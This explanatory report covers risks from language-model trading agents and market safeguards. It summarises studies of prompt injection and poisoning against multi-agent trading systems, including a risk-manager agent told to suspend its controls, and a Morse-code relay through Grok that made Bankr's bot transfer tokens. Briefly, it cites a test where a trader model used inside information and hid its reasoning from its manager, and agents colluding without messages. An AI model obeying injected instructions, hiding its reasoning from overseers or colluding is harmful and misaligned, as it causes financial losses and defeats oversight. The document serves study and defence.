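An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with limited human direction. Many recent trading agents use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read news and social media, weigh the evidence and choose which trades to place. Language models also follow instructions written in ordinary sentences, which gives outsiders another way to influence them.

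### From a false post to an order

Many of these systems divide the work among agents as a trading firm divides it among staff. Some agents read news, social media or company accounts and write reports, others combine the reports, and a final agent approves the order. An attacker who misleads one of the agents reading the sources may therefore influence the final agent without direct access to it.

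*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of false posts through such a system. Three analyst agents covered social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator combined their forecasts. The system used the language model gpt-4o-mini and traded Apple shares in a replay of November 2021. The attacker had no access to the system and could only add strongly negative posts about Apple to the social media feed. The table shows how much the attack changed the average forecasts, on the study's own scale, and the month's return.

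| Share of posts read that were false | Social media analyst's forecast | Coordinator's forecast | Return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.6 |
| 30% | −1.08 | −0.54 | −3.2 |
| 45% | −1.20 | −0.54 | −3.6 |
| 75% | −1.41 | −0.59 | −4.4 |

The coordinator's forecast moved only about half as far as the analyst's, because the other two analysts still had correct information. A single agent that read all three sources itself did worse, losing 5 to 6 points. When three coordinators each compared different pairs of reports before a fourth combined their views, the loss never exceeded 1.1 points.

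Small differences in these returns mean little. In another test, the false posts were randomly positive or negative, and the return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Random posts contain no useful information, so the gain was probably luck, and a loss of 1 or 2 points could be too. In a falling market, negative posts might save the victim money. Sua and colleagues also assumed that the false posts reached the analyst. Supplying 30% of what an agent reads about Apple would take a lot of posts, though an attacker might easily do so for a company that few people discuss.

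### Which agent the attacker reaches

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked each role in a GPT-4.1 trading system in turn. Analysts reported to two researchers, who argued for and against buying. A trader then made a proposal, and a risk manager made the final decision. The system made one decision a day for bitcoin and four large US shares from January to March 2026. The success rates below count only days on which the system would otherwise have decided differently.

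| Attack | Access needed | Success when the target was "sell" | Success when the target was "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news stories | Publishing online | 22% | 19% |
| Instructions hidden in social media posts | Publishing online | 30% | 24% |
| One researcher argues for the attacker's choice | Inside the system | 42% | 53% |
| Trader's goal reversed | Inside the system | 18% | 14% |
| Risk manager told to suspend its controls | Inside the system | 96% | 99% |

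The attack on the risk manager nearly always worked because no other agent checked its decision. False stories were far less effective. Raising their share of the news from 10%, the level in the main test, to 80% increased their success with "buy" from 19% to only 31%. The attack on the trader may have failed so often because the risk manager was still working properly and rejected the trader's proposals, although the study did not test this.

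Replacing the final decision-maker with a majority vote of three analysts gave uneven protection. False news succeeded in producing a "sell" decision 0.7% of the time and a "buy" decision 44% of the time. On nearly half the relevant days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the attacker needed only one more vote. Voting therefore protects best when no honest analyst supports the attacker's goal. In a falling market, some analysts may already favour selling, and one false report could then complete the majority. Under the conditional view, an attack would be expected to work this way, but the study did not test a crisis.

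An attack can change a decision without causing a loss. On a portfolio of $100,000, the attack on the risk manager cost an average of $43 per attempt, and a typical successful attempt cost nothing. Reversing the trader's goal increased the portfolio's final value by an average of $40. To make the victim lose money, an attacker has to choose a trade that will turn out badly, which is as hard as predicting the market. Repeated false news did more damage. It cut the voting system's lead over simply holding the same assets from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3.

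*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest loss, in tests of attackers with deeper access. Its agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 US stocks in a replay of one October. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" one followed a fixed sequence. Reversing the directions in the adaptive agent's instructions cut its return from 7.8% to 0.9%. Fake news cut its return from 11.6% to 5.3%, but the procedural agent earned 5.8% under the same attack, compared with about 1% without an attack in other tests. The study is therefore weak evidence that fake news reliably lowers an agent's return.

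In the most damaging attack, Yan and colleagues altered the record of what the agent owned. The procedural agent's record always showed shares it no longer had, so it kept selling them. Because the test allowed it to sell borrowed shares, its bet against a rising market kept growing, and it lost 61%. The same kind of attack helped the adaptive agent. Its record showed it owned no shares in a certain company, so it kept buying them, and the price rose.

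A real broker would probably have stopped the procedural agent much earlier, because its positions averaged about 6.5 times its capital, and brokers normally demand more margin or close positions before that point. The test also left out trading fees, which would have increased some of the other losses. For example, the adaptive agent with reversed instructions made 391 trades instead of 47.

All three studies replayed recorded prices, so they can show that an attacker can mislead an agent, but not that the agent's mistakes would affect anyone else.

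### Two thefts through Bankr

Thieves have already used one AI system to give orders to another. Bankr is a crypto service that carries out trades and transfers people request in plain language. It creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that uses it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

In early May 2026, someone asked Grok to decode a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankr's bot. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet, and the bot carried it out. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* put the value at around $200,000.

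The transfer was possible only because Grok's wallet contained a membership token that gave it wider permissions. Attack of the Fanboy reported that the attacker had sent the token, while The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reported that the attacker had found it there and that 80% of the money was later returned. An earlier version of Bankr ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers did not carry the protection over to the latest version.

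The theft did not require a technical fault in either program. Grok decoded a message, and Bankr's bot carried out an order from the account that controlled the wallet. The bot could check which account had sent the order, but not whether a stranger had supplied the words.

The second theft is less clear. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bankr stopped all transactions and promised to refund the losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) estimated the losses at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reported that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, some of which may have come from elsewhere.

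Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr's bot. But his explanation quoted a reply from the bot itself, which is weak evidence of how the bot failed. One victim, Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged into his account, which could mean that keys were stolen instead. The Merkle's article also mentions Morse code, but that detail may be about the first theft.

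Both incidents were thefts in the sense defined earlier. An attacker would have to influence many agents at once to disturb a whole market.

### One headline and hundreds of agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how many agents this might take. The researchers first gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and a description of the share's recent price, then asked each for an order. Some descriptions included an unsourced headline that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time they saw this headline, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly all the orders were for the entire holding.

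The models were also given real past hoaxes. All three sold every time in response to a fake press release that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000. People believed that release too, so this result is not evidence that the models are easier to fool than human investors.

When shown the hacked Associated Press tweet of 2013, which named Barack Obama, Google's model sold its shares in only 28% of cases. Most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", the model sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognised the original wording as a famous hoax, which would not help it with a new one. OpenAI's model almost always held its shares after this tweet and usually answered that the report needed confirmation.

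Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for one share worth $100. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price fell below $100. If someone sells q shares a second, the price should settle where the buyers take all of them, which gives a fall of

d = q / 80

in dollars. A steady sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes is about 733 a second, so the formula gives a fall of $9.17. The simulation gave 9.2%.

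For 400 agents, the formula gives a smaller price fall than the simulation. The headline reached 14 in 15 agents, and each made a decision every four minutes. If all the agents it reached sold, they would sell about 467 shares a second, which the formula converts to a fall of 5.8%. The simulated price fell by 9.6% on average, probably because the agents sold 300 shares at a time and several orders often arrived together. The model also made prices more sensitive to trading when they were already volatile.

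Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. With DeepSeek's model, crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% of runs with 150 and all runs with 300 or more. The next table shows how often the headline caused a crash under different assumptions.

| Setting | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original market | 93% | 100% |
| Mix of all three language models | 92% | 100% |
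| Five types of investor, such as savers and day traders | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because real agents do not share a schedule. Even in that row, 600 agents caused a crash in 97% of runs.

Agents could also worsen a crash they had not started. When a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2%, 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model also sold, deepening the fall to 17.3%. In the simple model from the first section, this corresponds to a g of about 0.47. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%, or a g of about 0.74. The widely used TradingAgents design takes over four minutes per decision, so faster models might make such agents more dangerous. Agents based on OpenAI's model did not react to falling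 prices and did not deepen this crash.

The market in the simulation was small. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which the researchers compare to a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The market for a major index future is much deeper. In the 2010 flash crash, when buyers were already scarce, Waddell & Reed's program sold contracts worth about $1.9 billion before trading paused. Selling as much would take around 64,000 agents with $30,000 each, all holding the same investment.

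The simulated price also recovered within minutes, because the other traders knew the share was worth $100 and never stopped buying. Real buyers don't know the true value or whether the headline is false, so a real fall could last longer. On the other hand, the models in the test had to respond with an order, while a real agent might be able to look for a second source before trading.

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading systems that use language models and found none that both recorded where news came from and checked it against another source. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, although a rule of this kind prevented most of the damage in the simulation. Seven of the designs had published code, none of which could send orders to a broker. Users have to add this connection themselves, and they may add safeguards at the same time.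 Two of the seven ran code written by the language model directly on the user's computer, so a planted headline could conceivably give an attacker access to that computer as well as cause a bad trade.

### Agents that learn to run

Agents might also start a run without an attacker. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti, compares two types of AI as simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. Q-learning programs learn by trial and error from the payoffs they receive, while language models reason from a written description of the situation.

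The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. The language models never did so in a strong economy. When conditions were neither good nor bad, some of the models stayed and others left, and their choices were hard to predict. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* attributes this to the models' different expectations of what the others would do.

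Anand and colleagues explain the unnecessary withdrawals by the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience stops a learner from trying something again. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action and updates it by

new score = old score + α × (payoff − old score)

where α sets how quickly it learns. Suppose that withdrawing always pays $100, while staying pays $110 in 19 rounds out of 20 and nothing in the other. Staying is better on average, at $104.50. But if α is 0.5 and the score for staying is 110, one bad round cuts it to 55. The program then prefers to withdraw, so it no longer sees the good rounds that would correct the score. It would have to try staying three more times, with a good result each time, before the score rose above 100 again.

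These results seem to conflict with Wang and Saxena's, whose language models mostly sold together. The difference in tasks probably explains this. In the fund, the right choice under middling conditions depended on what other investors would do, and the models could reasonably disagree about that. A headline about an accounting investigation is bad news for every shareholder, so the models had less to disagree about. Someone who wanted language-model agents to act together would do better with an alarming report than with an ambiguous one. Q-learning programs that read only prices would not respond to the report itself but might react to the price fall it caused.

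Both studies simplify heavily. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation, states that its results are not forecasts of real financial crises, and the same caution applies to these two.

### Similar models and shared suppliers

If investors use different models, their mistakes should partly cancel out. How much this helps depends on how similar the mistakes are. For n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

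n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. According to the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.68. With the same correlation, a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, so adding more would hardly help.

In one simulation, mixing three models reduced the fall in an outside crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because one of the three did not sell when prices fell. Mixing them gave almost no protection against a false headline, which made all three sell. Diversity therefore helps only if some of the models react differently to the event.

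Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in mid-2026 that AI agents could increase volatility in stressed markets if they reacted alike to the same information, according to cash.ch's *KI-Agenten können laut Notenbankerin die Marktvolatilität in Stressphasen steigern*. The Bank is studying this herding with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, including whether markets need an emergency switch for faulty AI models.

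Agents may not need to communicate to act together. Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB, cited simulated markets in which AI trading programs learned to collude without exchanging messages, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. She also mentioned a test in which a model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. If real agents behaved similarly, investigators could not rely on messages or on an agent's own explanation to find out why many agents had sold at once.

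Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). In the run on wholesale deposits described earlier, a large bank's reserves lasted two and a half days. If agents withdrew 10% an hour instead of 10% a day, the reserves would last two and a half hours, and the bank would probably need a central bank loan the same day. A false rumour like the one in Bulgaria in 2014 might start such a run.

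Agents also share suppliers. According to Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide about 64% of the world's cloud computing. The paper warned that finance also depends on a handful of companies for its most advanced models. Lagarde cited a case from June 2026, when a US export order led one provider to suspend two advanced models, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. Access to one returned only weeks later, and access to the other remained restricted.

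An attacker who disabled a model provider could cause a similar interruption. Agents that stop working cannot join a wave of selling, so the immediate danger would be that markets lose buyers and routine work goes undone. Secretly altering a widely used model could be worse because the agents would keep trading, but the provider's staff and thousands of customers would have a chance to notice the change.

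For now, few professional investors let agents trade freely. Lagarde cited a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI full or partial authority over trades or investment recommendations. Breeden said that investors still used AI mostly for less risky tasks such as research, although she thought that agents that trade by themselves could spread quickly. This is good evidence against an imminent crisis caused by language-model agents in large markets. It is weaker evidence for shares in small companies that are popular with private investors, where a few hundred similar accounts might move the price.

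### AI in the hands of attackers

AI could also make attackers more capable. Lagarde said that the latest models had completed every step of a simulated 32-step cyberattack, which models from late 2025 could complete only in part. Small improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If an attacker has only one try at each step and succeeds 90% of the time, it will complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it will complete all 32 about 52% of the time.

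Completing an attack in a simulation is still very different from disrupting an economy. A real bank may have staff who look for intruders, and a failed step may alert them. The intruder must then reach a system that matters and keep it down long enough to hurt other organisations. In Maschmeyer's terms, AI could speed up preparation, but victims who discover the intrusion could still shut the attacker out.

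The worst attacks described earlier also did not depend on such models. NotPetya spread in 2017, and the intruders at Change Healthcare used stolen login details. AI might matter most by letting more people attempt attacks that only skilled groups could manage before. This would weaken the containment view's argument that attackers have limited time and skill.

Defenders may also have less time to fix known flaws. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors financial risks, warned that the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. If companies install security updates once a month, on days spread evenly over the month, about 30% are still exposed three weeks after an update appears, compared with 99% after six hours. NotPetya did great damage even though Microsoft had already released a patch, so a similar attack could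 be much worse if companies had less time to install one.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. They have some advantages, since they can read the source code and do not have to hide. But someone still has to test each fix and install it on every machine, and a rushed change to shared software could cause an outage like Cloudflare's in November 2025.

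## Whether safeguards can stop a cascade in time

Markets have automatic safeguards because a crash can be over before anyone has decided how to respond. Brokers check orders before they reach an exchange, price bands limit how fast a single share's price can move, market-wide halts stop all trading after a large fall, and exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards. Banks, ports and hospitals need other safeguards because stopping their services is itself harmful.

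### How the market safeguards work

The earliest check happens before an order reaches the exchange. In the United States, brokers apply risk controls and price checks under the SEC's Market Access Rule, according to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). For example, a broker's software might reject an order to sell a million shares from a customer who has never sold more than a thousand.

Each share has its own price band, set around a reference price that is roughly the share's average price over the last five minutes (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). In 2016 the band normally extended 5% either side of the reference price for large companies' shares and 10% for most others. A recent guide by the broker StoneX still gives 5% for a large company.

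If such a share has a reference price of $100, nobody may trade it below $95. When the cheapest sell offer drops to $95, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if, before the countdown ends, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan, the industry agreement that sets the bands.

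The bands limit the speed of a fall but not its size. If a share fell steadily by 4% every five minutes, its reference price would fall too, and the share could lose 39% in an hour without triggering a trading pause.

A fall in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close triggers a market-wide trading halt, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m. The index could therefore fall by almost 20% in the last 35 minutes of normal trading without a market-wide halt.

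US exchanges are also preparing to trade shares at night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with an expected start on 6 December 2026. The lower limit is 20% below the closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. If a share closes at $100 and drops to $90 by 7:45 p.m., it can fall to $72 overnight. Reaching the limit does not automatically pause trading, but the exchange that lists the share may halt it for the rest of the night.

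| Safeguard | What sets it off | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's check | An order above the broker's limits | The order never reaches the exchange |
| Daytime price band | Best offer or bid stays at the limit for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, or 10 if extended |
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% | At least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |
| Overnight halt | Decision by the listing exchange | Rest of the night |

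Exchanges can also cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices. This protects a saver whose share sold for a cent, but it may discourage the buyers who would have stopped the fall. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares in a fund at $70 and sells the investments inside the fund for $90,000, expecting to make $20,000. If the exchange cancels the purchase and the price recovers to $98, the firm has to pay $98,000 to cover its sale and loses $8,000. A firm that expects this may not buy until the crash is over. Announcing clear rules in advance reduces the problem because buyers then know which trades will stand.

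### What a pause does to a cascade

A pause in trading helps only if something changes before the market reopens. In the model from the first section, a $100 million sale with a g of 1.1 grows to about $1.85 billion after ten rounds. If trading stops there and g is still 1.1 when the market reopens, the cascade resumes. If buyers have returned and g has dropped to 0.5, the remaining rounds add only about $260 million.

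Conditions often improve during a trading pause. Buyers can find money, firms can check whether their programs are faulty, and journalists can deny a false report. But brokers may also demand more margin from traders who can't sell anything to raise it while trading is paused, which could make g higher when trading resumes than it was before.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US safeguards made it harder to work out what some investments were worth. Share prices were already falling around the world because of fears about China's economy. The New York Stock Exchange's opening rules, which guard against a disorderly sell-off, delayed the start of trading in many shares. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs) did not start trading when the market opened. The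 funds themselves were trading, and many fell sharply.

The delays mattered because a delay in opening the shares a fund holds can cause a pause in the fund itself. Suppose half of those shares are trading and have fallen 6%, while the other half have not opened and may have fallen by anything from nothing to 20%. The fund's true loss is then between 3% and 13%. A cautious market maker will offer to buy only at a discount of about 13%, although the fund may be worth much more. That discount is enough to break through a 10% price band, which can pause trading in the fund.

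The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 of that day's trading halts to 327 exchange-traded products, a category that includes ETFs. But Markets Media reported an estimate, cited by SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar, that ETFs accounted for more than 1,000 halts, or about 85% of the total. Since 85% of 1,278 is about 1,086, the 1,278 probably includes halts in ordinary shares. On these figures, the affected funds halted about three times each on average, so one five-minute pause was often not enough to restore normal trading.

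Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs had at least one trading pause. They studied 926 of the funds more closely, comparing the top and bottom quarters on several measures. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds whose order books had thinned most were five times as likely to pause as those whose books had thinned least. The largest difference was in how closely funds normally moved with the S&P 500. Those that moved most closely with it were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least closely. Investors who want to leave the whole market quickly tend to sell funds that move with the index.

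The study uses the pauses only as a sign that a price had moved sharply, so it cannot show whether they helped. Other evidence suggests that some were unnecessary. If a share did not trade in its opening auction, the exchange set its first reference price at the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. For example, a fund worth about $97 with only a bid at $60 and an offer at $100 would get a reference price of $80. A 10% band would then block trades above $88, so nobody could buy the fund at a fair price. An industry analysis reported by the SEC found that most pauses occurred in securities without an opening trade. A change to the reference-price rule took effect in July 2016.

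The ICI, which represents investment funds, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of ETFs. It had an interest in defending ETFs, but the heads of two exchange companies also blamed the rules, which their own markets applied. The law firm Katten noted that exchanges had no uniform approach to such conditions. Although the safeguards did not start the sell-off, applying them separately to shares and funds left traders without the information they needed to price the funds.

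### Rushing to sell before a halt

A trading halt can affect prices before it starts. In the "magnet effect", traders who fear being unable to sell rush to do so as the price falls toward the threshold, and their sales trigger the halt.

Suppose trading in a share will stop if its price falls from $100 to $93, and that each small price move is equally likely to be up or down. The chance of reaching $93 before returning to $100 is

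q = (100 − p) / 7

where p is the current price. A trader who needs to sell can do so immediately, at an extra cost of $0.15 per share, or wait for a better offer and risk being caught by the halt. If a 15-minute halt would cost the trader $0.20 per share, selling immediately makes sense only when q is above 75%, which means a price below $94.75. If trading would stop for the whole day, at a cost of $2 per share, it makes sense once q is above 7.5%, or just below $99.50. Every rushed sale then lowers p and gives the next trader more reason to hurry.

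By this reasoning, a long halt triggered by a small price fall is the most likely to cause a rush to sell, and the US system of short halts after falls of 7% and 13% should cause less of one. The prospect of a halt can also slow selling, because a seller who expects buyers to return during the pause has a reason to wait.

The effect is hard to identify in a real crash. On 9 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 7% by 9:34 a.m., four minutes after the opening (Fortune, 2020). Traders may have rushed to sell before a halt, but index futures had also dropped almost 5% overnight and reached their own limit. Sellers who couldn't trade below that limit presumably had orders ready for the opening, so the index might have fallen as far without the prospect of a halt. Separating the two explanations would require comparing many falls of similar speed, some near a threshold and others far from one.

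Some limits have since widened. The overnight limit on US index futures is now 7%, according to NBC 6. To improve pricing, China's exchanges raised the daily limit for shares in companies with official risk warnings from 5% to 10% in July 2026, according to Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026). A wider limit lets prices adjust sooner and gives traders less reason to rush, but it allows larger losses before trading stops.

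### Whether a manipulator could use a halt

Deliberately halting trading in one large company's shares would be expensive. The manipulator would have to keep offering shares at the bottom of the price band for 15 seconds while other traders bought them. If those traders bought 20,000 shares at $95 and the price returned to $100, the manipulator would lose $100,000. Fake orders would not avoid this problem, because orders at the best price are the first to trade and cancelling them ends the 15-second countdown.

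Halting trading in a small company's stock would cost less than halting a large company's, but it would affect few other investors. Repeating the pricing problem of August 2015 would require halting trading in a large part of the stocks held by major funds, which no trader could plausibly afford.

False news is a more realistic way to cause a market-wide halt. The false tariff headline of April 2025 raised the S&P 500 by over 7%, and a similar move downwards could have stopped trading. However, a halt works best against this kind of attack. An AP reporter corrected the 2013 White House hoax in 132 seconds, so a 15-minute halt would have given traders ample time to hear the correction. A rumour about a bank's hidden losses could do more damage, because traders might still believe it when trading resumed.

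An attacker could also interfere with how a trading halt is announced. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data*, an unofficial summary, says that the NYSE can announce a halt through its own data feeds or a public website if the usual system fails. Programs that read only the usual feed might miss the notice, but the exchange can still refuse to trade.

### Limits inside each firm

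European regulators have concentrated on stopping bad orders earlier. A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted a 2024 review of trading firms, which found that most had controls, but that these varied and were not always robust. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, then published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026. The briefing is not binding, but it explains EU rules that are.

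Those rules require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send and how often a strategy repeats automatically. ESMA treats hard blocks, which a trader can't override, as compulsory and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold.

Large orders need extra limits because trading programs split them into small ones. Suppose a firm wants to sell €5 million of shares in slices of €50,000, and a bug makes the program continue after the hundredth slice. A limit of €1 million per order would not stop it, because each slice is below that limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order and to the running total as well, which would stop the program at €5 million.

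Both the trader and a separate risk team must also monitor a firm's algorithms in real time. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to stop it without that company's consent. ESMA adds that frequent small adjustments to an AI model can accumulate into a large change that nobody has tested. Firms should also consider the signals from such models when setting their limits.

These controls work well against mistakes but much less well against deliberate sales. Waddell & Reed intended to sell $4.1 billion of futures in 2010, so a limit that allowed the sale would not have stopped it halfway. The controls also apply to one firm at a time. In the simulation described earlier, 400 misled AI agents crashed the market, although none of their orders would have looked unusual to a broker.

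### A kill switch for faulty AI

A market-wide kill switch could restrict trading by many firms at once. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question for research, not yet a plan, and did not specify which authority would operate the switch or what signal would trigger it.

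The speech still marked a change, since the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, as Seers (2026) reported. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that in April the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and had said it was testing AI risks through scenarios and simulations.

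Nobody is ideally placed to operate a shutdown switch for automated trading. A trading firm can stop its own programs but can't see what others are doing. An exchange sees every order on its own market but may not know which model produced it. A regulator could collect both kinds of information, though probably not within seconds. The company that supplies a model could cut off every customer at once, including those that use it for other purposes.

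Deciding what should trigger the switch is just as difficult. A switch triggered by falling prices would largely duplicate existing circuit breakers, while one triggered by many programs behaving alike would have to distinguish a fault from a sensible response to bad news.

Even a very accurate detector could raise too many false alarms. A US trading year of 250 days contains 19,500 five-minute periods. Suppose an AI meltdown occurs once in ten years, and a detector recognises 95% of meltdowns but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal periods. It would wrongly stop the market about 20 times a year, or roughly 200 times for each meltdown it caught. To limit false alarms to one a year, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.005%.

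A false alarm could do harm because trading programs buy as well as sell. ESMA describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception now, and AI may come to guide many of these programs. In the simulated market described earlier, other traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price fell, so selling 200 shares a second would lower the price by $2.50. If a kill switch removed half the buyers but not the seller, the price would fall by $5. Stopping all trading for a few minutes is therefore probably safer than switching off only the AI programs, unless the authorities know exactly which ones are at fault.

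A kill switch would also give attackers a new target, because someone who learned what triggers it could try to imitate the signal, much as false benefit claims could provoke stricter checks on honest applicants. Requiring a person to confirm the alarm would make this harder but would delay the shutdown. Breeden herself considers it unrealistic for a person to approve everything AI agents do, but approving a rare emergency stop is a much smaller task.

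### Systems that cannot simply pause

A trader can usually wait 15 minutes, but a hospital may need a patient's records immediately, so systems like the hospital's need a way to keep working during repairs. Breeden suggested several options for important financial firms, including a completely separate system that can take over, or the ability to rebuild quickly on machines with nothing installed ("bare metal").

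A spare system gives much less protection if it shares weaknesses with the main one. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in only 0.25% of attacks. If half of each system's failures come from a shared weakness, such as a common password system, both fail in about 2.6% of attacks, roughly ten times as often.

Protected copies of data are useful only if they are recent and correct. A bank that handles five million payments a day and copies its records every night could lose track of up to five million payments. Hourly copies would reduce that to about 200,000. But if an intruder had been altering records for ten days, the copies made in that time would contain altered records too. The bank would have to restore an older copy and check 50 million payments, so it needs old copies as well as new ones.

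Breeden also asked whether one bank could take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. This would work best if only one bank had failed. If a bank with 30% of all customers stopped working, the others would have to serve about 43% more people. If the attack hit a supplier the banks shared, there might be no working bank to take over. Breeden wants authorities to treat such simultaneous failures as more likely than they have so far.

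Manual work and spare suppliers have the best record in the cases described earlier, and both limited the damage from NotPetya. But they cost money every year, and a company that cuts them may not notice the difference until an attack.

Recovery plans also need testing. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan works on the first attempt only about 60% of the time. A rehearsal can reveal the faulty steps if it includes the inconvenient ones, such as actually switching off the main system.

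Breeden also wants firms and their suppliers to install security updates faster, because attackers can study an update to find the flaw it repairs. But a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped many firms at once in 2024. Installing an update on a small group of machines first limits this risk but leaves the others exposed for longer.

### Markets that no single authority can halt

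Even within one country, related markets can have different limits on how far prices may fall. Before the market opened on 24 August 2015, the E-mini future had fallen to its 5% limit, while SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen further, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). A similar gap could appear in the new overnight trading, since index futures could fall only 7% but funds could fall 20%. Traders who could no longer sell futures might sell the funds instead, when few people were buying.

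The problem is greater across borders because a halt in one country can move the selling to another. A US market-wide halt covers US shares and options, but foreign exchanges can stay open and most crypto markets never close. A bank in London that can't sell its American shares may sell European ones to raise cash. However, the halt also gives foreign traders a clear warning that something is wrong.

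An authority can require firms in its own country to keep control of the software they use. Under EU rules, a European firm that trades using an algorithm from an unregulated foreign supplier remains solely responsible for it. But the EU can't use this rule to stop the same algorithm in New York or Singapore. If thousands of customers around the world used it, each country would have to act separately, and sellers could move to whichever market was still open.

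Breeden called for cooperation through the G7 and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In June 2026 the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks of AI further. Such talks could produce shared thresholds and an agreed way to warn other countries, but they do not give anyone the power to stop trading worldwide.
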